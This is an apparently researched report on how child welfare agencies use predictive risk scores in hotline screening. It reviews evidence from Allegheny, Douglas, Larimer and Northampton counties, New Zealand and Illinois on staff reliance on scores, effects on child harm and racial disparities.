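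The researchers first checked whether staff used the tool. Staff investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, but they chose different ones. Among referrals with a correct placement score of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The researchers saw no policy change that could explain the increase, although the county lowered the age for mandatory field screens at the same time.

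Staff used more than the displayed score to decide which referrals to investigate. If they had followed only the score, they would have investigated the same share of referrals at each displayed score, whether or not it was correct. But when the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 and the correct score was higher, they investigated almost 60% of the referrals, compared with about 30% when the displayed score was correct or too high. Among the families they investigated, the agency accepted more than half of those whose displayed score was too low for services, compared with 15% of the others.

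Staff were less successful at discounting scores that were too high. They investigated these referrals less often than others with the same displayed score, but only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all referrals that showed V1's "mandatory screen-in" flag, and 57% of those that showed it by mistake.

In a 2022 re-analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared referrals with the same correct score, adjusting for the allegation, the month and the call worker. Their counts show how many flags the fault hid.

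| Referrals after the launch | Flag shown | Flag not shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have had the flag | 891 | 1,958 | 2,849 |
| Should not have had it | 41 | 8,056 | 8,097 |

More than two thirds of the 2,849 referrals that should have had the flag did not show it. Staff still investigated 77% of the 2,849, up from 65% of similar referrals before the launch, and the rate was about the same with or without the flag. Most of the referrals missing the flag still showed fairly high scores on the screen, so staff had some warning.

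The 41 mistaken flags are more worrying. They multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, and the agency was less likely to accept these families for services afterwards. With so few cases, the increase in investigations was not significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02), but it may reflect automation bias in the cases where the county pushed hardest for an investigation.

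The study's main weakness is that the fault did not affect families at random. Setting a count to zero changes nothing if the true count is zero, so the fault probably lowered scores mostly for families with long records. Staff could read those records and hear the caller, so they may have investigated these families for ordinary reasons, without suspecting that the score was wrong. Nobody could reproduce the fault to find out which earlier referrals it would have affected, so the study could not check whether staff already treated such families differently before the launch. The results are good evidence that staff did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they could recognise a wrong score.

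The researchers also point out that many staff had learned to screen referrals before the AFST existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that this matters, because less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions without the tool. Senior workers were also far more likely than less experienced ones to investigate referrals with similar scores and characteristics. Newer staff may have agreed with the score for good reasons, but as experienced people leave, the hotline loses those with the most practice at screening without it.

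### How often supervisors override the default

Published override rates for V1 range from 23% to 39%. In the 2022 analysis, staff closed 23% of the referrals that should have had the flag. Most of those referrals never showed a flag for a supervisor to override, but the rate was similar among those that did. The 2020 paper implies that staff closed 34% of flagged referrals, and the county's own evaluation implies 39%.

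The differences probably come from which referrals each analysis included. In the 2022 paper, staff investigated 57% of all referrals after the launch, compared with about 45% in the 2020 paper, so the same team must have selected or counted referrals differently.

These rates also come from before V2 and before the county widened its low-risk protocol, so they are a poor guide to how often supervisors override the current defaults.

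### What Allegheny's screeners knew about the model

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny hotline. They spent about 37.5 hours there and saw staff take 32 calls, of which seven led to a recommendation using the AFST. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. The sample is too small to show how common any practice was, but the observations help explain the patterns in the fault study.

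Staff often had information the model lacked. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from a father's records, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another, staff investigated despite a low score because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. Staff also discounted repeated calls when they thought separated parents were reporting each other out of spite.

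The screeners knew much less about the model itself. Several remembered being trained to run the tool, but few recalled being told which features it used or how it weighted them. The county had withheld these details from them because it feared that staff would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted, although it had published long reports on the model.

Staff tried to work out for themselves how the tool set the score. They bet on what a score would be, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Some of their conclusions were right, such as that past referrals raise the score, but others were wrong or only partly right. For example, they thought naming more people always raised the score, but the model gives a negative weight to the number of children. One screener told the researchers that the allegation made no difference, then saw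 a score rise after new allegations were entered. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.

Keeping the model's workings secret does not seem to have fully prevented staff from trying to influence the score. One worker described holding back when entering allegation types, to avoid raising the score unfairly. Staff who misunderstand the model may also override a sound score because they have guessed wrongly what produced it.

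### Pressure to agree

Workers had attended or heard about monthly meetings where county analysts discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk default. They knew of no official limit on overrides but believed they sometimes exceeded an unspoken one. Some said they had recommended or approved investigations against their own judgement. One supervisor did not want "to be accused of not using the tool".

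The designers meant the written reason for an override to prompt reflection, but staff saw it as tedious extra work. They rarely got a useful reply. Some recalled replies that only explained why the score was right, and several had stopped giving feedback. They thought they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had given up on improving it.

Caseworkers complained about needless investigations, which put pressure on supervisors to open fewer. Supervisors also found it hard to explain a visit that a score had prompted, because caseworkers could not see the score. One supervisor closed a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare caseworkers the work.

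This pressure makes the rise in agreement after the launch harder to interpret. Staff may have investigated more high-scoring families because the score gave them useful information, or because they expected someone to ask why they hadn't. Their own accounts of their decisions don't settle which explanation is right. One screener said that the score had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers then saw that person switch from closing a referral to investigating it after seeing a score that was high but below the threshold for the default.

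### Safety today and placement within two years

Many of the workers also doubted that the score measured what they wanted to know, which was whether the child was safe now. The model instead predicts removal over the next two years. One screener noted that the agency's involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal, since only the agency could remove the child.

The county had chosen the longer horizon on purpose. In 2018 a deputy director said the difficulty was getting staff to trust the score, but Kawakami and colleagues found that trust was only part of it. Some workers rejected the idea of investigating a family because of what might happen in two years, while others accepted it in principle but did not know how to combine a high long-term risk with a minor allegation. Both groups need a policy on when long-term risk alone justifies a visit, and more confidence in the model's accuracy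 would not help them much.

Others found the score useful in particular situations. All four supervisors and some screeners used it when they were unsure. One thought it could correct for personal bias about things like a dirty house, and another followed it more when in a hurry. Following it more in a hurry is risky, because research in other fields has found that time pressure makes people rely too heavily on automated advice. A screener also thought decisions had become more consistent since the tool was introduced. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says one of the tool's aims is to make screeners' use of data more consistent.

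### What teams said in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, made soon after the county introduced its tool. Unlike interviews, recordings don't depend on what workers remember and are willing to admit. The county randomly assigned teams to see the score or not. Researchers transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 referrals, and the teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral. Teams with access looked at the score after first discussing the referral.

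Team members paid attention mainly to very high and very low scores. If such a score matched their decision, they said so and moved on. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that matched the team's decision. Scores in the middle frustrated team members. A caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number", and a score of 8 didn't help a team that was torn over a difficult referral. Kawakami and colleagues heard the same complaint in Pittsburgh about scores from 10 to 14.

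A score of 8 was more informative than the team realised. In Douglas County, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of placement within two years, compared with 35% for those who scored 20. The screen showed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the score.

When a score surprised them, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool and kept their decision. They gave three kinds of reason:

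- **Too much history.** They thought that old records inflated some scores, while a family with no record could score low despite a recent crisis such as a divorce. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns.
- **Too much weight on certain facts.** They suspected that parents' drinking pushed scores up even when nothing linked it to danger for the child.
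- **Missing context.** The model could not tell whether a family was already getting help, whether the caller was reliable or which parent the child was living with.

Some of these objections were sound. Douglas County's model uses nothing from the current report, so its score cannot reflect a newly reported injury. But caseworkers also assumed that the score took into account parents' criminal records, which the model does not use. They sometimes guessed the score before looking at it, and expected a long record to mean a high score. In one exchange, a caseworker kept to a guess of 8 after hearing that the family's history was "not too bad".

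The researchers found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. The team had planned to close both but acted on the concern after seeing the scores, which were 16 for a child with unexplained cuts and 20 in a case of alleged sexual abuse. The researchers found no organised resistance to the tool. Caseworkers consulted it as instructed but mostly kept to the decisions they had already made.

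Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between the scores and the teams' decisions, and take this as confirmation that the tool had little influence. But the estimate is so imprecise that a score ten points higher could be associated with odds of investigation anywhere from about 60% lower to 80% higher. The lack of association also can't isolate the tool's effect, because teams might investigate high-scoring families more often even without seeing a score. The conversations are better evidence, although they come from one county during the tool's early months, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

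*Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025), by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who also co-wrote the study, analyses the randomised trial itself. According to Eiermann and colleagues' summary, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals but no more likely to close low-risk ones. That fits the two changed decisions in the transcripts and suggests that caseworkers worry more about missing a child in danger than about making a needless visit. Processing time was reportedly about 5% shorter with the tool. If that applies to the team's discussion, the tool would save a little over half a minute per referral.

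*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports that supervisors of investigations in Northampton County also changed their decisions mainly for the children at highest predicted risk. A low score may be less persuasive because a supervisor who closes a case because of it takes the blame if the child is hurt.

### Colours, reasons and training

The way a score is displayed can influence staff separately from the risk it predicts. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a western county where the screen showed each score with a colour and a risk category. They compared referrals whose predicted risks fell just above and just below each boundary between categories, where the families should be nearly alike. Crossing from orange ("high") to red ("very high") raised both the investigation rate and the use of the more formal investigation track. Most of the other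 boundaries made no difference.

The researchers also report that the tool's overall effects were small and faded over time, even as teams consulted it more often. The paper is a draft and not entirely consistent. It describes a before-and-after comparison of morning and afternoon meetings, but later says that unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible. It says in one place that the tool raised investigation rates for low-risk referrals and in others that it lowered them. The colour result comes from a separate method and is easier to believe.

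Screeners could make better use of a score if they knew which factors produced it. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was about to introduce a model. Teams there already spent much of their time sorting the facts of a case into those that raised the risk and those that lowered it. The researchers built several displays and concluded that the most useful one listed how much each factor had raised or lowered the child's score.

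For a logistic regression, the calculation can be as simple as multiplying each weight by the difference between the child's value and the average. In the earlier made-up model, each referral in the past year added 0.4 to z and each recent placement added 1.1. Suppose the average child has one referral and 0.1 placements. The ten-year-old brother has three referrals and one placement, so his referrals contribute 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.8 and his placement contributes 1.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.99. Together they raise his predicted chance from the average child's 12% to 45%. A supervisor who knows that he was placed only because his mother was in hospital can see from the 0.99 how much of the score to question.

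A list of the features behind a score explains the prediction but not what endangers the child, because LASSO can give all the weight to one of two overlapping features. Zytek and colleagues also found that explanations can introduce biases. They tested their displays with 13 experts and 12 other people, which is useful for design but does not show whether explanations improve decisions at a working hotline.

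De-Arteaga and colleagues are similarly cautious about displaying the AFST's inputs. Staff might have noticed the false zeros, but they might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. Reading those records is probably how they avoided many of the errors. A safer design would link each input to the record behind it and let screeners review the call and the history first.

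Training needs to cover what goes into the score, what it leaves out and which outcome it predicts. Douglas County gave its caseworkers three hours of training, and some still did not know which records the model used. Staff also need to see the percentages, since workers in both counties dismissed middle scores they did not know how to read. New staff should practise without the score, because they don't have years of experience working without it.

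Agencies could test different score displays on old referrals before changing the live screen. Screeners would decide each case with different displays, and a few scores would be wrong on purpose. This would show whether an explanation helps screeners catch errors or only makes them more confident, without putting a family at risk. Practice cases cannot reproduce the pressure from monthly override reviews, so an agency would also have to change how it handles disagreement with the score. It could review whether screeners had good reasons for their overrides, instead of only counting them, and tell staff what it did with the reasons they gave.

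## Measuring the effects on children and on racial gaps

Even if a model predicts placement accurately, its score helps a child only if it changes the screening decision and the new decision leaves the child better off. Staff may ignore the score, or may have planned to investigate the family anyway. An extra investigation may also achieve little. In Larimer County, Colorado, the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so it might have learned nothing new from another visit.

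An investigation can help a lower-risk child more than a higher-risk one. Suppose it would lower one child's chance of serious harm from 40% to 38% and another's from 15% to 5%. An accurate model would give the first child the higher score, but an agency with time for only one investigation would prevent more harm by investigating the second child's case.

To measure whether a tool helps, researchers need two groups of similar families, one whose screeners can see the score and one whose screeners can't. Random assignment is the most reliable way to make the groups similar. The outcome data should also come from outside the agency, because changing which families the agency investigates also changes how many findings and placements it records, whether or not children are safer.

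### The Larimer County trial

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran such a trial from November 1, 2020 to March 29, 2022, and report it in *Better Together?*. The first time a household was reported, software randomly showed its scores to the screening team or hid them. The household kept that assignment if it was reported again. In the Douglas County trial, assignment instead depended on the team and the day, so a family with several referrals could be in both groups. That trial was also too small to detect effects on children.

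The Larimer analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. It compares all the children whose team could see a score, whether or not the team looked at it, with all those whose team could not. The result is therefore the effect of offering the tool.

Teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool. The tool also did not shift investigations towards high-scoring children, and in both groups the investigation rate hardly varied with the score. An earlier draft reported that the tool slightly weakened the link between high scores and investigation. Grimon and Mills now attribute that result to 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool.

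To see whether children were safer, the researchers used statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research links to maltreatment, starting 30 days after the first referral.

| Hospital visits | Visits per 1,000 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.07 |
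| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. All six measures fell, but none of the decreases meets the usual standard of p below 0.05. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% fewer visits to 2% more.

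The researchers also put the six measures on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index". The tool lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and the 95% interval for the reduction ran from almost zero to 0.10. For comparison, children whom the agency removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. The tool had a much larger effect on the share of children in the worst 1% of the index, which fell by 60%. However, that group had only about 47 children, and the researchers had not planned the test beforehand.

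Two checks support the result. Families in the two groups went to hospital about equally often overall, so parents do not seem to have avoided doctors. For 11% of the children assigned to the tool, the team tried to see the score but it was unavailable. Those children did about as well as the group without the tool, as we'd expect if seeing the score made the difference. The trial found no significant change in later referrals or removals, though it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

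### From 29% to 21%

The February 2026 version of *Better Together?* uses all 4,681 children and reports a 21% fall in injuries. An earlier abstract gave the fall as 29%, and people still quote that figure. The earlier version's main hospital results covered only the 3,431 children referred in the first year of the trial, because those referred later had little time to have a hospital visit before the records ended in June 2022. That reason is sensible, but the restriction was not in the registered plan.

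The researchers had registered the trial and its outcomes publicly. They added detailed plans for the hospital records in September 2022, six months after the trial ended but before they received the data. They listed the types of visit but did not specify how to combine them. An earlier version of the harm index left out visits for substance abuse or exposure. For the full sample, it gave an effect of 0.049 standard deviations, which just missed significance at the 5% level. With those visits included as a sixth measure, the effect is 0.050, which is just significant. The estimate barely changed, so the difference in significance matters little. The researchers also listed dozens of primary outcomes, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance.

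The random assignment had errors. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which developed the tool, also ran the assignment software. The software overwrote some assignments, so the researchers excluded 238 children. The centre's attempted fix then assigned siblings separately if the records listed no mother, and put the whole family in the group with the tool if any one child was assigned to it. A family of three such siblings therefore had a one in eight chance of being in the group without the tool, instead of one in two. The researchers adjusted for this. Another 80 children switched from the group without the tool to the group with it. If we assume that none of them had a harmful hospital visit, the effect in the earlier analysis shrinks by about a quarter and is no longer statistically significant.

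The trial is still the best evidence that a hotline score can make children safer, because it was randomised and the agency did not write the hospital records. The tool probably did some good in Larimer County, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the data only just rule out no effect.

### How a score could help teams that don't follow it

Oddly, children did better with the tool even though it did not lead teams to send more investigators to high-scoring families. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history, so teams could concentrate on the new information in the call.

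The tool made teams' notes about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, although they did not have the score. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from harder referrals, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

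Among children whom teams chose not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool. The researchers take this as their main evidence that teams got better at recognising which referrals they could safely close. But these children made up 70% of the sample, so by a rough calculation they account for about five sixths of the total reduction in harm. If teams had moved the children in most danger into the investigated group, the investigations must have prevented nearly all the extra harm those children would have suffered. The same pattern could also arise by chance if the group with the tool happened to contain healthier children. The injuries that investigators found are evidence against chance, since a healthier group should have had fewer.

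This explanation doesn't fit very well with the Douglas County transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues studied, in which teams mostly kept their first decisions. A team could still have looked harder at a family's circumstances after seeing a score, but there is little sign of this in the recordings.

### Black children in the trial

Without the tool, teams in the Larimer trial investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. The gap was about 13 points smaller with the tool, but only 170 of the children in the trial were Black, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

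The clearest result is that, among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children far more often than other children, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The registered plan also included an analysis that used the full range of scores instead of dividing it at the median. In an earlier version of the paper, that analysis showed no significant change, and neither did one that added hospitals' records of race.

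Gaps in harm among children by race, ethnicity, sex and family income also shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the reductions were highly significant when taken together. The researchers withdrew that claim in the February 2026 version because they found an error in how they had used a statistics program.

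In a second randomised trial, Baron and colleagues tested a score later in the process by giving it to supervisors of investigations in Northampton County. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

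The score directed more intervention to high-scoring children in Northampton, but not in Larimer. The fall in later referrals is encouraging, but referrals are weaker evidence than hospital visits because more placements could on their own reduce referrals.

### Before and after the launch in Pittsburgh

Allegheny County decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons. It instead commissioned researchers at Stanford University, led by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert, to compare referrals from before and after the AFST's launch.

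Their 2019 evaluation of V1 used an interrupted time series, which tracks a monthly rate before a change and tests whether its level or trend is different afterwards. According to the summary by Allegheny County DHS, the researchers compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the four months in between because the tool at first scored only referrals that named a child already known to the county.

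The share of children screened in had been falling before the launch and largely stopped falling afterward. Nobody can tell whether it would have stopped anyway. Investigated children became more likely to have a case opened, or to be referred again within two months if the agency opened no case. The researchers counted both outcomes as signs that the child had needed an investigation. Investigators could not see the score, so they cannot have opened a case because of a high score. The improvement faded somewhat over time, especially for Black children.

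New referrals within two months rose slightly among children who were screened out. Most of the increase was among children aged four to six, for whom the county had just dropped the mandatory field screen. At about the same time, screeners had begun making their own recommendations to supervisors. The evaluation therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and these policy changes. It found no improvement in consistency between screeners, though only 11 had handled enough calls to compare.

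The county's summary highlights a smaller racial gap in case openings, which came partly from opening more cases for white children. The evaluators were more cautious, reporting "no large or consistent differences across race/ethnic or age-specific subgroups" in the effects.

#### Adding a comparison group

The second Stanford evaluation also tracked mandatory referrals, for which staff do not use the AFST. If an outcome changed just as much for mandatory referrals as for discretionary ones, something other than the tool probably caused the change. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, a September 2023 summary, compares the period before the launch with October 2019 to March 2021.

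| Outcome | Discretionary referrals | Mandatory referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | Up 2 percentage points | No change possible |
| Case opened after investigation | Down 20% | Down 18.4% |
| Referred again within six months | Down, except at the highest risk | Up |
| Removals in the six-month follow-up | Down (p < 0.001) | Down by less (p = 0.80) |

Case openings fell 20% where staff used the tool and almost as much where they did not, which suggests that the tool had little to do with the fall. The county attributes it to other changes in policy and practice. One possible cause is the March 2019 rule that stopped overdue investigations from automatically becoming open cases. The fall also makes the 2019 evaluation harder to interpret, because that evaluation treated a rise in case openings as a sign of better screening.

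The fall in removals was statistically significant in one group but not in the other, which does not establish that the two falls differed in size. That would require a direct test of the difference, and the county's summary gives none. The result for new referrals is more persuasive because they moved in opposite directions in the two groups. However, the later period includes the first year of the pandemic, when schools closed, and teachers' calls probably affect discretionary referrals, which include truancy and neglect, more than mandatory ones.

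The evaluation gives good evidence that staff became less likely to investigate low-scoring children and substantially more likely to investigate high-scoring ones.

### Comparing racial gaps with unaffected referrals

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, used mandatory referrals to study racial gaps specifically. Their method, called triple differences, works as follows:

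1. Calculate the gap between Black and white children in removals after an investigation.
2. Subtract the gap before the launch from the gap after it.
3. Do the same for mandatory referrals, and subtract that change from the change for discretionary referrals.

For example, if the gap fell from 5 points to 2 for discretionary referrals and from 4 to 3.5 for mandatory ones, the estimated effect of the tool would be a fall of 2.5 points. The method assumes that the two gaps would have changed by the same amount without the tool. It cannot estimate the tool's effect on racial gaps in screening, because staff investigate every mandatory referral, so that group has no screening gap to compare. For screening, the researchers rely mainly on before-and-after changes.

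The paper went through several versions before the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* accepted it in May 2026. The later figures here come from the county's 2023 summary and from Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*.

| Version | Screening gap, all referrals | Screening gap, highest scores | Removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | No significant change | Down 9.6 points (98%) | Down 2.9 points (76%) |
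| 2023, in the county's summary | Down 46%, significant | Not given | Down 73%, significant |
| 2024, in the county's review | Smaller, but size and precision varied by score | From 10.6 to 1.8 points (83%) | From 4.3 to 1.2 points (73%) |

The results for the highest scores and for removals are similar in each version, but the result for all referrals differs. In 2022, Rittenhouse and colleagues found no significant effect on the overall screening gap, while their July 2023 abstract reports that the tool reduced it.

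The effect at the top of the scale makes sense because the software sets a default there. When the same score leads to the same default for every family, staff have less room to treat Black and white families differently. But when the county launched the tool, it also stopped requiring field screens for children aged four to six, and that change applied only to discretionary referrals. Comparing discretionary with mandatory referrals therefore can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the tool.

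A smaller gap is not necessarily better for children. The 2022 version states that it does not address whether reducing disparities improves welfare. Equal investigation rates at the same score are fair only if the score means the same thing for both groups, which was not true of V1's highest scores. The gap could also close because staff investigate more white families, which is an improvement only if those investigations benefit children.

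### Why the score alone could widen the gap

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions of Allegheny's workers with those the AFST would have produced on its own. They found that following the score alone would have led to a wider gap between Black and white children than the workers' decisions did. The finding held after the county corrected the identity numbers in the researchers' data.

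GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a referral that a researcher watched a worker consider. A relative had reported a filthy house, parents using cocaine and a one-year-old left unsupervised. The parents' records showed past drug problems. But someone from the agency had visited and found a clean house, a mother who was at home full-time and had been sober for a year, and a father who had a job but said he was using drugs again. The old records could raise the family's score, but the visitor's new findings could not affect it.

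According to a separate study cited in a news report published by the Pulitzer Center, the tool would have recommended investigating two thirds of Black children and about half of all other children if it had selected a similar share of calls on its own.

These findings and those of Rittenhouse and colleagues can both be right because the two teams made different comparisons. Suppose, hypothetically, that before the tool arrives, the investigation rate is 10 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Following the score alone would produce a gap of 16 points, and staff who can see the score produce a gap of 7. Rittenhouse and colleagues would compare 10 with 7 and correctly conclude that the tool narrowed the gap, while Cheng and colleagues would compare 16 with 7 and correctly conclude that the workers narrowed it.

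For the Larimer trial, Grimon and Mills worked out which children would have been investigated if the same share, 30%, had been chosen by score alone. The gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller when teams had the tool than they would have been with the score alone, though some of these differences are imprecisely estimated. Choosing by score alone would also have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the tool did.

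The results can also differ because Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest effect on screening among families with the same very high scores, and in the ACLU audit, Black households were more likely than others to have such scores. A default can therefore remove the gap between Black and white families who score 20 while sending investigators to more Black families overall. The stricter an agency makes its defaults, the closer it comes to following the score alone, so evidence from a tool that staff can easily override does not apply to one they must follow.

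Stapleton told reporters that the tool is "not decreasing the impact among Black families". A comparison with the score alone cannot test that claim, because it leaves out what staff did before the launch. The 2022 re-analysis of V1's faulty scores did compare the periods before and after the launch. It found that the tool had not changed racial disparities, which contradicts Rittenhouse and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the software fault hid most of the high-risk flags in that period, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found the strongest effect on screening at that flag.

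### The county's claim that three studies agree

In its 2023 summary, Allegheny County DHS describes a "striking alignment" between the second Stanford evaluation, the Rittenhouse paper and the Colorado trial, because all three found smaller racial gaps. The summary's table shows which reductions were statistically significant.

| Study | Outcome | Share of the gap eliminated | Marked significant |
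|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | Investigation | 32% | No |
| | Case opened | 92% | Yes |
| | Removal within six months | 100% | No |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, 2023 | Investigation | 46% | Yes |
| | Case opened | 91% | Yes |
| | Removal within three months | 73% | Yes |
| Colorado trial, 2023 | Investigation | 50% | Yes |
| | Harm in hospital records | 56% | Yes |

All eight results are in the same direction, but only one of Stanford's three is statistically significant. According to the estimate in the table, the removal gap disappeared, but that estimate is so uncertain that the gap may not have changed at all.

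The Stanford and Rittenhouse studies also use records from the same county and the same tool. If some other change in Pittsburgh narrowed the gap after 2016, both estimates of the AFST's effect could include the effect of that change. Their close agreement on case openings is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies of two separate counties would be.

The county lists the Rittenhouse paper among "other independent studies", but two of its three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract to the county. They disclose this in the 2022 version and state that nobody commissioned the analysis. Their involvement is a good reason to want a replication by researchers with no stake in the tool, especially since the result for overall screening changed between versions. It does not make the results wrong, and they know the data better than most.

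The Colorado results have weakened since the county published its table. The February 2026 version no longer reports a significant reduction in hospital disparities, and the result for investigations depends on small groups of Black children and on how the researchers divide the scores. Eiermann also warns in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that most research of this kind covers a single jurisdiction, and he includes the 2022 Rittenhouse paper among studies whose external validity is "largely uncertain".

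The county has stronger evidence for its claim that the AFST has not widened racial gaps compared with earlier practice. None of the three studies found that a tool widened the gaps, and neither did the Northampton trial or the re-analysis of V1. The evidence that the AFST greatly narrowed the gaps comes mainly from one county and from a paper that two of the tool's developers co-wrote.

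## Deciding whether to adopt, keep or withdraw a model

Most agencies that have decided whether to use a predictive model had far less evidence than Allegheny and Larimer counties have since produced, and they seldom based the decision on accuracy. New Zealand's government stopped a study before officials had scored any babies. Illinois cancelled a contract after the deaths of children whom the model had not flagged, and Oregon dropped its hotline tool after three and a half years. Allegheny County has kept the AFST for more than ten years.

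### New Zealand's halted study

New Zealand's model was more ambitious than a hotline tool because officials considered using it to score children at birth, before anyone had reported a concern. Rhema Vaithianathan, who later led the AFST team, and colleagues developed it using government records on families receiving benefits. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, describe an early version that used 132 variables and was tested on records of 57,986 children. It predicted substantiated maltreatment by age five with an AUC of 0.76, about the same as V2 of the AFST.

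In November 2014 officials sent a testing plan to Anne Tolley, the new minister for social development. They proposed to score every child born in 2015, about 60,000 babies, and check two years later whether the high-scoring ones had a record of maltreatment. Tolley wrote on the paper, "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", and stopped the work. She had understood that officials would withhold help from high-risk children to see what happened to them.

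Tolley misread the study plan, since the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* states that child protection staff and the police would have acted on every report as usual. But the objection had some merit. According to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015), the briefing paper itself warned that information about a very high-risk child might sit in the system without anyone requesting it or acting on it. The design required officials not to act on the scores, because doing so would have changed the outcomes they were trying to observe.

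Vaithianathan also disliked the design. She asked how anyone would explain a death after officials "knew they were high risk at birth", and she wanted to put the tool into use under close scrutiny instead. Susan Morton, who ran a long-term study of about 7,000 New Zealand children, described a compromise in which researchers observe families but make sure services reach any who seem at risk, which protects the children but weakens the test somewhat.

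The ministry had commissioned three ethical reviews and then three reviews of the main one. But McLean reports in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* that it had also asked an ethics committee to hear its application in secret. The public learned of the plan only in July 2015, from the papers with Tolley's note on them. Tolley later doubted that the model ever had "social licence", meaning broad public acceptance.

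The ministry then tried the model on old, anonymised cases in a simulated intake centre, so no child could be affected. VINE's *Predictive risk modelling trialled for child protection intake decision-making* (2017) reports that the model improved accuracy by similar amounts across ethnic groups, but that it referred more Māori children than staff did, and the project team did not know why. As of October 2017 the government had not decided to use it. The halt in 2014 is poor evidence about the model itself, because Tolley objected mainly to the study and to how officials meant to use the scores.

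### Illinois and the 90% scores

Illinois used Rapid Safety Feedback, a model from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner Mindshare. The model scored each child in an abuse report from 1 to 100 for the danger of death or severe injury. In December 2017 the state's child welfare director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", according to the Associated Press (2017).

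The Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool* gives three reasons for the state's decision, drawn from the *Chicago Tribune*'s reporting. Alerts had overwhelmed caseworkers, several children who died had not been rated high-risk, and a former director had awarded the contract without competitive bids.

The wording of the scores was a serious fault on its own. The system showed staff that 4,100 children had at least a 90% probability of death or injury. If that had been true, about 3,700 of them would have been killed or hurt. Eckerd Connects explains in its *Response to Chicago Tribune Story* that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of severe harm, and that it corrected the "confusing" language once someone pointed it out. A case can closely match past cases of severe harm and still be very unlikely to end that way,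 because thousands of cases that ended safely may look the same. Comparing the stated percentages with what happened to the first few hundred high-scoring children would have exposed the problem.

Eckerd also replied that the 4,100 were under 3% of more than 150,000 cases. That fairly answers the complaint about the number of alerts, but not the one about their content.

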